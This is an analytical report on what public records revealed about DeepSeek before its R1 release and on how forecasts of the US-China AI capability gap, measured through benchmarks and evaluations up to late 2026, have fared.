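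The weights fit Kratsios's account better than The Information's. Kimi K3's weights match the 152 cores of the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks of 72 chips. Nvidia's usual eight-chip Blackwell servers contain the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores. Moonshot may have started K3 on one kind of system and trained it on another, or The Information's sources may have been wrong about the servers. The small B200 or B300 component in Kimi K2.7-Code suggests that Moonshot had used both kinds by the time K3 came out.

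## What public records showed about DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply. Most investors and officials had paid the company little attention until then. Its history can therefore be used to test how much an outsider could have learned before R1 by combining all these kinds of sources.

### What was public, and when

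The first clue was how much High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, spent on chips. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, for Waves, a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr, gives figures for the fund's two clusters. Firefly-1 cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 chips. Firefly-2, from 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. *High Flyer*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a January 2021 Chinese press report on Firefly-2. In 2022, High-Flyer's researchers explained at an Nvidia conference how they trained models efficiently on that cluster, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

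| Date | What became public | Where |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | High-Flyer's second chip cluster | Chinese press |
| 2022 | Its method for using the cluster efficiently | Nvidia conference |
| 11 April 2023 | Its plan to build large models | Company announcement |
| 23 May 2023 | DeepSeek's name, its aim of building AGI, and the 10,000 A100s | Liang's first interview |
| November 2023 | An office of about 2,000 square metres in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district | Chinese press |
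| January 2024 | DeepSeek's first large models | Weights and papers |
| 6 May 2024 | V2, at a very low price | Weights and paper |
| 9 June 2024 | A profile of High-Flyer as an AI pioneer | *Financial Times* |
| June 2024 | Coder V2, a model for programming | Weights and paper |
| 17 July 2024 | Liang's account of V2 and of the shortage of chips | Second interview |
| September 2024 | Jobs offering the use of a top chip cluster | LinkedIn |
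| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1 | DeepSeek's website |
| By 31 December 2024 | The second interview in English | ChinaTalk |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, with its size, training text and chip-hours | Weights and paper |

DeepSeek shared its research publicly. In an opinion piece for Institutional Investor, investment consultant Angelo Calvello counted more than ten DeepSeek papers from before January 2025 and noted that the company had been posting about its research on X since October 2023. But its early releases attracted little interest. According to Global Neighbours' *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*, the model released in January 2024 "barely made a dent in the market", and V2 changed that four months later.

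The second interview came out in July 2024, although Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) date it to November 2024 in *DeepSeek*, a ChinaTalk newsletter. Two separate translations are date-stamped 17 July 2024, one published together with the first interview and the other by Yu Lili (于) (2024), in *Unveiling DeepSeek*. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's own translation, *Deepseek*, the interview came out "this past July".

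The November date may refer to ChinaTalk's translation. The translation's introduction mentions R1-Lite-Preview, so it can't be older than 20 November, and ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) quoted it on 31 December. People who relied on ChinaTalk for an English version waited at least four months.

### What the founder said

Liang gave only these two interviews before R1, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. In the first, he said that DeepSeek would work on AGI, starting with language models, and would publish most of its results but not build applications. High-Flyer would fund the work because venture capital investors wanted a quicker return. He hired for ability over experience and gave most core technical jobs to people at most two years out of university.

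He also said High-Flyer had gradually increased its number of chips from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then to 10,000. A few would have been enough for trading, he said, and the rest were for research. Yu added that, according to the Chinese business press, no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such chips. At the time, people in the industry commonly thought that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000 A100s.

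By the second interview, DeepSeek had released V2 and started a price war by charging 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said that DeepSeek still made a small profit. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world leaders to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. He said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

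State institutes had also announced that they were building AGI, but those announcements turned out to be poor evidence. Liang's statements deserved more weight because outsiders could check some of them. The press had reported on the chip cluster two years before he discussed it, and by July 2024 anyone could download V2.

An analyst could also have combined the two interviews with the V2 paper to estimate how quickly High-Flyer's chips could train a model. V2 used 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens, so by the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens) its training took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% of that speed, High-Flyer's 10,000 chips could have trained V2 in about 11 days, and a model needing three times the compute in about five weeks. V3 later used slightly more than three times V2's compute.

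This calculation assumes that the whole cluster was free and worked smoothly as one system, and DeepSeek actually trained V3 on newer chips. But by May 2024 an analyst could tell from the public figures that DeepSeek had enough computing power to train a much larger model, without knowing how many Hopper chips it owned.

### Who noticed in time

The day after V2's release, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies were now competitive. They noted that DeepSeek had developed its own new design and that V2 had needed a fifth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B. They thought the V2 paper was probably the best of the year for the detail it shared.

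SemiAnalysis also checked whether the price was plausible. DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s could produce more than 50,000 tokens a second, which would earn $50.40 an hour at its prices. Such a server cost about $15 an hour in China, so DeepSeek could cover the cost by keeping its servers busy about 30% of the time. SemiAnalysis was less sure by January 2025, when it wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek was probably selling at cost to win customers.

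Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about V2 six days after SemiAnalysis did. He predicted in *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024) that "Made in China" would become as normal for AI models as for electric cars and drones. The American engineer Andrew Carr told the *Financial Times* in mid-2024 that V2's design was "very unique", and 36Kr reported that he had used V2's training setup for his own models. ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" in the introduction to its translation.

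All of these people recognised that DeepSeek was good at research, but none of the passages quoted here predicted R1 or a fall in share prices. Praise for AI work is also common, which makes any one instance less informative. The SemiAnalysis article that admired V2 also called a Microsoft model "seriously impressive" and another Microsoft team's method "even more amazing". Calvello quotes a blog that called DeepSeek a "game-changer" in mid-2024, but bloggers say this about many AI companies. Patel and Nishball's praise was more useful because they gave reasons readers could check, such as the low training compute.

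Claims of foresight made after the event are weaker evidence. In a July 2025 podcast, Economy and Zegart (2025), Amy Zegart, who co-wrote the Hoover study of DeepSeek's staff, recalled a meeting she attended at Stanford a couple of weeks after the market fell. She said R1 had surprised markets and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for "a couple of years". DeepSeek was less than two years old at the time of the meeting, and people often remember having been less surprised than they were. But it is easy to believe that computer scientists who used open models already knew the company.

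Schneider and colleagues wrote that even China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the price war in May 2024, or with 36Kr's description of DeepSeek as one of China's seven large-model start-ups. Perhaps most people in the industry noticed DeepSeek's prices but few read its papers.

### What did not reach Washington

In *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), Brian Chau, the founder of an AI start-up, blamed Washington's inattention to DeepSeek on its separation from the technology industry. In an extract in his newsletter, From the New World, he wrote that he never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024, and estimated that common knowledge in the industry takes about two years to get there. This is one person's experience, but other evidence supports it. In the week of the market fall, a month after the weights of V3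 went online, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

What the intelligence agencies knew is harder to establish, because most of their work is secret. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised. The article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. That seems likely, though an agency could have written a warning that no senior official read.

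Better monitoring of public sources would not have revealed some important facts about DeepSeek any earlier. Outsiders could not know V3's scores or chip-hours before 26 December, or test the finished R1 before 20 January. They also could not know that DeepSeek's free chatbot would top the app charts, or that investors would mistake the cost of one training run for the cost of the whole company.

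Public records did show the chip cluster, Liang's aims, V2 and the preview of R1. Language can explain only a small part of the failure to use this information. The interviews were in Chinese, but DeepSeek published its papers in English, and the *Financial Times* profile appeared more than seven months before R1.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, gave Congress a better explanation in April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he argued that the government lacked people with the technical skill to assess foreign models, so its first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. He recommended a team that included people who had worked on frontier models and could estimate the abilities of unreleased ones. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence analysts also needed clearance before contacting American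 companies, because the agencies treated such calls as foreign intelligence collection. The people who had tested V2 mostly worked at those companies and at universities.

Beliefs about China also mattered. Calvello thinks investors assumed that the American lead was insurmountable, that money would protect it and that export controls would hold China back. People with these beliefs had little reason to read a Chinese hedge fund's papers. Gregory Allen, who spoke at the same hearing as Fist, said in *DeepSeek* that the company "did not come out of nowhere" and that its January 2025 models were comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. Fist put the gap at about eight months. Anyone who had expected a two-year gap would have been surprised, even if they had heard of DeepSeek.

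### Could official recognition have predicted it?

In February 2025 the Jamestown Foundation argued that observers might have predicted DeepSeek's success from its government recognition, its closeness to leading research institutions and its network of technically skilled affiliates. It expects the next such surprise to come from a company with similar connections.

Jamestown points out that Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology was recognized as a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. The Hangzhou government also named it an "innovative medium and small enterprise", and Beijing DeepSeek helped draft a national data security standard. Jamestown also cites the office's location in Zhongguancun, near universities and state institutes. The affiliates include High-Flyer and other companies connected to Liang.

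In a footnote, Jamestown provides the numbers needed to test the argument. In Zhejiang province, 8,463 companies received the high-tech certificate in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. These figures count only each year's new certificates, which last three years, so the total number of companies holding one was higher.

| Indicator | Companies that shared it |
|---|---|
| High-tech certificate in Zhejiang, 2023 | 13,191 |
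| High-tech certificate in Zhejiang, 2020 | 8,463 |
| Hangzhou's "innovative" label | 1,274 |
| Drafters of the data security standard | 30 |
| Large-model start-ups named by 36Kr, July 2024 | 7 |
| More than 10,000 advanced chips, May 2023 | At most 5 |

An analyst who picked one company at random from the 2023 certificates would have had a 1 in 13,191 chance of choosing High-Flyer. Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, so the list may have included a second parent of a frontier developer, which would raise the chance of picking either one to only about 1 in 6,600. The city's label went to 1,274 companies, so at most that many had both the label and the certificate. Reducing 1,274 companies to a watchlist of ten would require the remaining indicators to eliminate more than 99% of them.

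Nothing beforehand distinguished this standard from China's many other national standards, each with its own drafters, so the list of thirty drafters narrows the search less than it seems to. The location indicator is also broad, since Zhongguancun has thousands of other technology companies. Jamestown doesn't estimate how many companies had all these features, so readers can't tell whether the combination was rare.

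The 2020 certificate went to part of a hedge fund, three years before DeepSeek existed. It would have been useful only to an analyst who already suspected that the fund would start an AI company.

Jamestown's point about affiliates is more convincing, mainly because one affiliate owned 10,000 A100s. A press report counted only five companies with that many, though the true number may have been somewhat higher, since chip owners had reasons to exaggerate or conceal their holdings. Owning the chips was also obviously connected with training large models, so it would still have been a far better indicator than the certificate. Its main weakness is that it misses start-ups that rent their chips.

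The Cipher Brief similarly suggests that intelligence analysts could have started with Hangzhou, because the city runs the country's largest programme of computing vouchers, worth up to 250 million yuan a year to model developers. But the vouchers were open to other developers, and the annual budget was a quarter of the 1 billion yuan that High-Flyer had spent on Firefly-2. The article also treats the Zhongguancun office as a sign of a serious company, but its 1,950 square metres have room for perhaps 200 people, which is common for a technology company in Beijing.

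### Did citation counts predict it?

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) also argued, in *Could've seen it coming*, published in the week of the market fall, that its Critical Technology Tracker had made the advance foreseeable. The tracker counts the most cited 10% of papers in each field. Between 2019 and 2023, Chinese institutions published 36.5% of these papers in machine learning, compared with 15.4% for American institutions.

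The figures are evidence against the belief that China lacked capable researchers, and ASPI had been publishing such data since early 2023. They made a strong Chinese model more plausible, but a national share does not identify a company or a date. According to ASPI, China overtook the United States in machine learning in 2017, so the indicator would have been equally positive in every year from then to 2025. ASPI also found China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies, so a lead did not single out machine learning as the field where a surprise was likely.

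The comparison also depends on the field. In natural language processing, the field closest to language models, the United States and China had nearly equal shares of highly cited papers, at 24.8% and 24.1%. Nor does a country's share of these papers measure the strength of its models. China's share in machine learning was more than twice that of the United States, but its best models were still months behind in January 2025.

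ASPI adds that Tsinghua University, where several DeepSeek researchers studied, ranked second in the world in machine learning. This supports Liang's statement in 于's second interview that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. But Tsinghua's graduates also work for DeepSeek's competitors, so the university's rank could not have shown which company would do best.

### Ranking the sources

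The table ranks the sources by how much they would have helped an analyst judge DeepSeek on 1 December 2024, before V3 was released.

| Rank | Source | What it would have shown | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released models and their papers | V2 was close to the best open models and cheap to train and run; a reasoning model was on the way | Confirms capability |
| 2 | Founder's interviews and Chinese press | 10,000 chips, secure funding and a plan to do research | Nominates |
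| 3 | Specialists who had read the papers | V2's design was new | Nominates |
| 4 | Author lists and job advertisements | A growing technical team with access to a large cluster | Nominates, weakly |
| 5 | Company records and patents | Liang's other companies and earlier work on clusters | Adds background |
| 6 | Register of AI services | DeepSeek had a working product | Adds background |
| 7 | Official recognition and location | Features shared with thousands of companies | Little |
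| 8 | National citation shares | China had many good researchers | None for a single company |

Analysts use the sources in this table for two purposes. They use nominating sources to decide which companies deserve a closer look. These sources can be wrong fairly often, because an unnecessary look takes only an afternoon of testing, but they have to narrow thousands of companies to a manageable number. Confirming sources have to show what a company can do, and only a released model that outsiders can test does this well. The paper helps explain the result, but the scores in it come from the developer.

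Analysts make mistakes when they treat a nominating source as confirmation. High-Flyer's ten thousand chips did not prove that it could train a good model, and in May 2023 nobody outside the company could have known whether it would. Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because hundreds of Chinese models came out in these years and nobody could test them all carefully.

A practical routine would be:

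1. List the companies that have something rare and necessary, such as a very large stock of chips or enough money to rent one.
2. Add companies whose papers specialists praise for a specific, checkable reason.
3. Test each new model from a company on the list within days, and compare its scores, price and training compute with those of the best American models.
4. Report the result to the people who need it, with the size of the gap and the reasons it may change.

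In July 2024 the first step could have used just two counts from 36Kr's articles: at most five companies with over 10,000 chips, and seven large-model start-ups. DeepSeek was in both groups, so the combined list would have had no more than eleven names. The other six start-ups were probably Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI, because people in the industry usually grouped them together. Liang expected two or three of the six to survive, and Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are among the leading Chinese developers in 2026. The list would have missed Meituan, which entered the field later.

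An analyst following this routine would have added DeepSeek to the list in May 2023 and confirmed its ability by testing V2 in May 2024, eight months before the markets reacted. The analyst could not have known in May that R1 would arrive the following January, but after the preview on 20 November could reasonably have expected a full version within a few months.

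## How forecasts of Chinese AI capability have fared

The specialists who noticed DeepSeek in 2024 praised its research but made few predictions that anyone could later check. Others have made predictions about Chinese AI with specific dates since at least 2019. Scoring those predictions requires a measure of how far behind Chinese models were, and the available measures disagree by several months.

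### Measuring the gap in months

A capability gap in months is how long ago an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has just matched. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, and counts how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

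How far an open-weight model lags depends on the day the gap is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The gap was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it makes sense to compare models at the same point in their release. When their weights came out, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The gap therefore narrowed across these three Chinese models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in 2024.

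The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. The software estimates the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

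CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the gap at eight months.

CAISI evaluated Zhipu's next big release in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, and Barry describes a separate version for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute published a cybersecurity estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

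| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
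| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

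### Why the figures differ

Some of these figures compare open-weight with closed models, and others compare China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the results often overlap. But an open-weight comparison leaves out Qwen4-Max and ByteDance's closed Doubao models. If one of them is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the national gap is smaller than Raschka's three months. Companies in the same country can also differ a lot. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

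The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. Epoch's figures suggest that Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity than overall, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

A larger difference comes from who chooses the tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. Developers can pick tests that suit their model, or train it on problems similar to those in a public test. Test questions that are public may also end up in the training data by accident.

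In software engineering, CAISI can compare results from a public test and a private one. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private PortBench, which tests models on rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

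Tuning for public tests probably explains part of this, but private tests may also require different skills. V4 Pro also did badly on one of CAISI's public tests, solving 32% of a set of hacking challenges compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder links Moonshot's uneven results to allegations of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Uneven scores are consistent with both distillation and ordinary tuning, so they can't show which explanation is right.

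CAISI has an institutional interest in the result. NIST, its parent agency, now calls it CAISSI and says its tasks include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It is therefore unlikely to have deliberately selected tests to favour a particular result, although outsiders cannot inspect PortBench.

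Old tests also become less useful as models improve. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so those tests are of little use for measuring the gap between them. SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the years since 2022 into eras and using different tests for each.

All these figures use public release dates. American developers keep stronger models in-house for a while, so their actual lead over Chinese developers may be longer, unless the Chinese companies hold models back for as long. Safeguards have a smaller effect. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, while Mozilla reports that Artificial Analysis scored two leading American models as customers receive them. CAISI's approach is better for judging what a developer has achieved.

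A reasonable summary for 2026 is three to eight months. A forecast that missed by less than that range cannot fairly count as wrong.

### The forecasts

The table includes predictions and some dated judgements about the present that people used as predictions. OpenAI's estimate comes from The Washington Times (2025), which reported a talk by Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials. Recorded Future, which published the study *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), is an American threat-intelligence company. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

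| Date | Forecast or judgement | Evidence | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Allen Institute for AI: China "poised to overtake" the US in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025 | Citation trends | Broadly right about the top 10%; a poor guide to models |
| June 2021 | *South China Morning Post* headline on Wu Dao 2.0: researchers "surpass Google and OpenAI" | Number of parameters | Wrong about capability |
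| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao's survey of Chinese language models | 26 models | A description, with no clear forecast to score |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding in *Foreign Affairs*: Chinese models "at least two or three years behind" | Conversations with Chinese researchers | Too long |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google: the US is two or three years ahead | Partly the supply of chips | Too long |
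| About August 2024 | OpenAI to US officials: four to six months ahead of its competition | Its own unreleased model | Right about the time, surprised by the company |
| February 2025 | Jamestown Foundation: the next "DeepSeek event" likely to come from "a company embedded in a similar network of beneficial affiliations" | Official recognition, location, corporate ties | Too vague to score |
| Spring 2025 | Trivium China: "highly possible that another DeepSeek is lurking among these registrations" | State register | True, but of about 2,000 companies |
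| May 2025 | Recorded Future: Chinese models "likely currently three to six months behind" | Mostly public test rankings | Roughly right; too short by stricter tests |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future: China "unlikely to sustainably surpass the US's AI leadership by 2030" | Money, talent, chips, models, regulation and adoption | Open; holding so far |
| July 2026 | Axios: "China just erased America's AI lead" | Test rankings in the first day | Too strong |

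### Papers and parameters

The Allen Institute for AI extended citation trends and expected China to pass the United States in stages, with the most-cited papers last. ASPI's citation counts support that forecast for machine learning but not for natural language processing, where the two countries stayed almost level. The forecast for the most-cited 1% of papers is harder to score because papers from 2025 need several more years to collect citations.

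The institute's forecast about papers was fairly accurate, but it was a mistake to treat papers as a sign of who would build the best AI systems. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023.

In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Many reports mistakenly treated this as evidence that China had moved ahead. The two totals were not comparable because Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them. Wu Dao's total alone was also not enough to estimate its training compute.

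The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported record results for Wu Dao 2.0 on nine tests. These results were better evidence than the model's parameter count, but the academy had chosen the tests itself. Wu Dao 2.0 never became widely used. OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months after the academy announced the model, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match ChatGPT.

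### Interviews and chips

By 2023 expert opinion had swung the other way. Ding and Xiao's April survey mostly described models that Chinese developers had already built. Two months later they joined Helen Toner, then at CSET, to write *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* for *Foreign Affairs*. They reported that Chinese researchers they spoke with thought Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind, and they argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead.

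On Epoch's index, the gap since 2023 has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. Epoch could include only models with enough test scores, so it may have missed how weak most Chinese models were in early 2023. The essay's description of that moment may therefore have been fairly accurate. But anyone who took "two or three years" as the time until a Chinese developer caught up with the then-current American models would have been badly wrong. The essay's argument about regulation remains untested, because Congress did not pass the kind of law its authors had in mind.

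Eric Schmidt gave almost the same estimate in May 2024. That November he told an audience at Harvard that he was shocked by how close China had come, because he had expected the restrictions on advanced chips to keep its models weaker.

The first half of that reasoning has held up well. Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that China's own chip industry was "unlikely to meet the rapidly growing demand for AI accelerator chips". A year later, practitioners at an AI conference in Shanghai put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

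The measured American lead in models is a matter of months, despite a sevenfold lead in computing power. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that American companies have "a commanding resource lead, but can't seem to pull away in capabilities." Part of the explanation is that a count of computing power by country omits the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and Graylin and colleagues write that frontier training still relies largely on such chips. Chinese developers have also found ways to train with less computing power, and they can learn from what American developers publish or sell.

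Chip forecasts are therefore more reliable as predictions about chips than about model capability. Graylin and colleagues mention projections from Congress that China will make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028. That forecast names a product and a year, so people will be able to check it, but it does not imply that Chinese models will be weak until then.

### Estimates based on tests

Before releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told senior US officials in a briefing that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Mulligan said that DeepSeek appeared five months after the briefing. DeepSeek's R1 came 130 days, or a little over four months, after the release of o1-preview. Both intervals fall within OpenAI's range.

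OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to catch up. It could judge from its own work how hard the step to reasoning models was, which helped it estimate how long a competent rival would need. But it could not use that knowledge to identify the rival. DeepSeek's papers and information about High-Flyer's chip holdings would have helped, and both were public.

The estimate deserves less credit than a written forecast. Mulligan described it in June 2025, after the outcome was known, and a company has little reason to repeat estimates that turned out wrong. Officials also heard it from a company that benefits when the government believes it is ahead.

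Recorded Future's written estimate of three to six months relied largely on public Elo scores, which rank models by comparing them in pairs, often by having ordinary users choose the better of two answers. Users can judge whether an answer is clear and pleasant more easily than whether a long program works, so these rankings may overstate a model's ability. The estimate fits the shorter figures for 2026 but is below CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro.

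Recorded Future added that the gap was shrinking. The evidence is mixed. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. But the analysis of 17 tests found that the overall gap had been smallest around the release of R1, four months before Recorded Future wrote. Recorded Future's forecast for 2030 will be hard to score even then, because readers could disagree about what "sustainably" and "leadership" mean.

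Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model that was judged too quickly. It came out on 16 July 2026 and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the results on the 35 tests that Moonshot had chosen and published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

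A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to write code that exploits 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models.

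These tests show that the lead had not disappeared, but they do not establish how far behind Kimi K3 was in general, because they covered only cybersecurity and the model's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. Raschka's figure of 95 days is a fairer summary of the model as a whole. That gap was still small enough to surprise people who had relied on the estimates of six to 12 months that Axios describes as common at the time.

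### The search for the next DeepSeek

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the closest thing to a second DeepSeek event. Trivium and the Jamestown Foundation had both looked for the next DeepSeek in 2025, so Moonshot is a test of their methods.

Trivium's remark about another DeepSeek was correct, since Moonshot was in its spreadsheet. But the remark would not have helped an analyst find Moonshot among about 2,000 companies, and counting entries would have led the analyst away from Moonshot, as it would have from DeepSeek.

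Trivium did better with its forecasts about the industry. It expected thousands of new entries within a year, and Qian's later collection had more than 6,000 records by November 2025, up from 3,739 in April. It also expected companies to stop competing over basic models and turn to applications, and application registrations have since grown much faster than model filings. Graylin and colleagues report that the exhibition in Shanghai had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. But the state register has kept gaining filings, so the number of companies with some kind of model has not fallen in the same way.

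The Jamestown Foundation did not name a candidate. Moonshot fits part of its description, because it is based in Beijing and its founder studied at Tsinghua University. But Recorded Future noted in May 2025 that Tsinghua's teachers and graduates had also founded Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan. The description would have suited all four companies and many smaller ones, so the forecast would have looked just as successful if Kimi K3 had come from any of them.

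Recorded Future's own list was more useful, although the company did not present it as a search for the next DeepSeek. It named 13 Chinese companies that contributed to the country's language models, including seven of the eight developers that analysts follow most closely in late 2026. The eighth, Ant Group, was missing. Most of the 13 were already well known when the list was compiled, so choosing them did not take much foresight. But the list is short enough for analysts to test every new model these companies release.

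Tests of released models gave the best warning about Moonshot. In November 2025, eight months before Kimi K3, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier, so the next surprise might well have come from another company. Still, the evaluation was good reason to test Moonshot's next model at once.

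### How much the record can support

The errors varied with the type of evidence. Forecasts based on papers and parameter counts overestimated Chinese models, while those based on interviews and chip supply underestimated them. Estimates based on test scores came closest, although headlines written on the first day of testing overstated the results. Official recognition and register entries produced no testable forecasts about particular companies.

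A plausible explanation for this pattern is that citations and parameters are easier to produce than a good model, so counts of them overstate capability. Estimates based on chip supply understate it because they leave out rented chips and better training methods. Testing the models comes closest to measuring capability itself.

The evidence for the pattern is thin, though, because there are only one or two forecasts from each kind of source. If errors fell in either direction at random, two forecasts would err in the same direction half the time. The estimates that were too high came mostly before ChatGPT, and those that were too low came just after it, so the period may matter more than the source. People also remember Wu Dao 2.0 and Schmidt's estimate because they were so wrong, while nobody has collected the many unremarkable forecasts that were roughly right.

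The test-based estimates were also easier to get right. Recorded Future's estimate of three to six months described the present, and OpenAI was looking only a few months ahead, while the *Foreign Affairs* estimate implied a forecast for the next two or three years. Estimates based on test scores might be no more accurate over that period.

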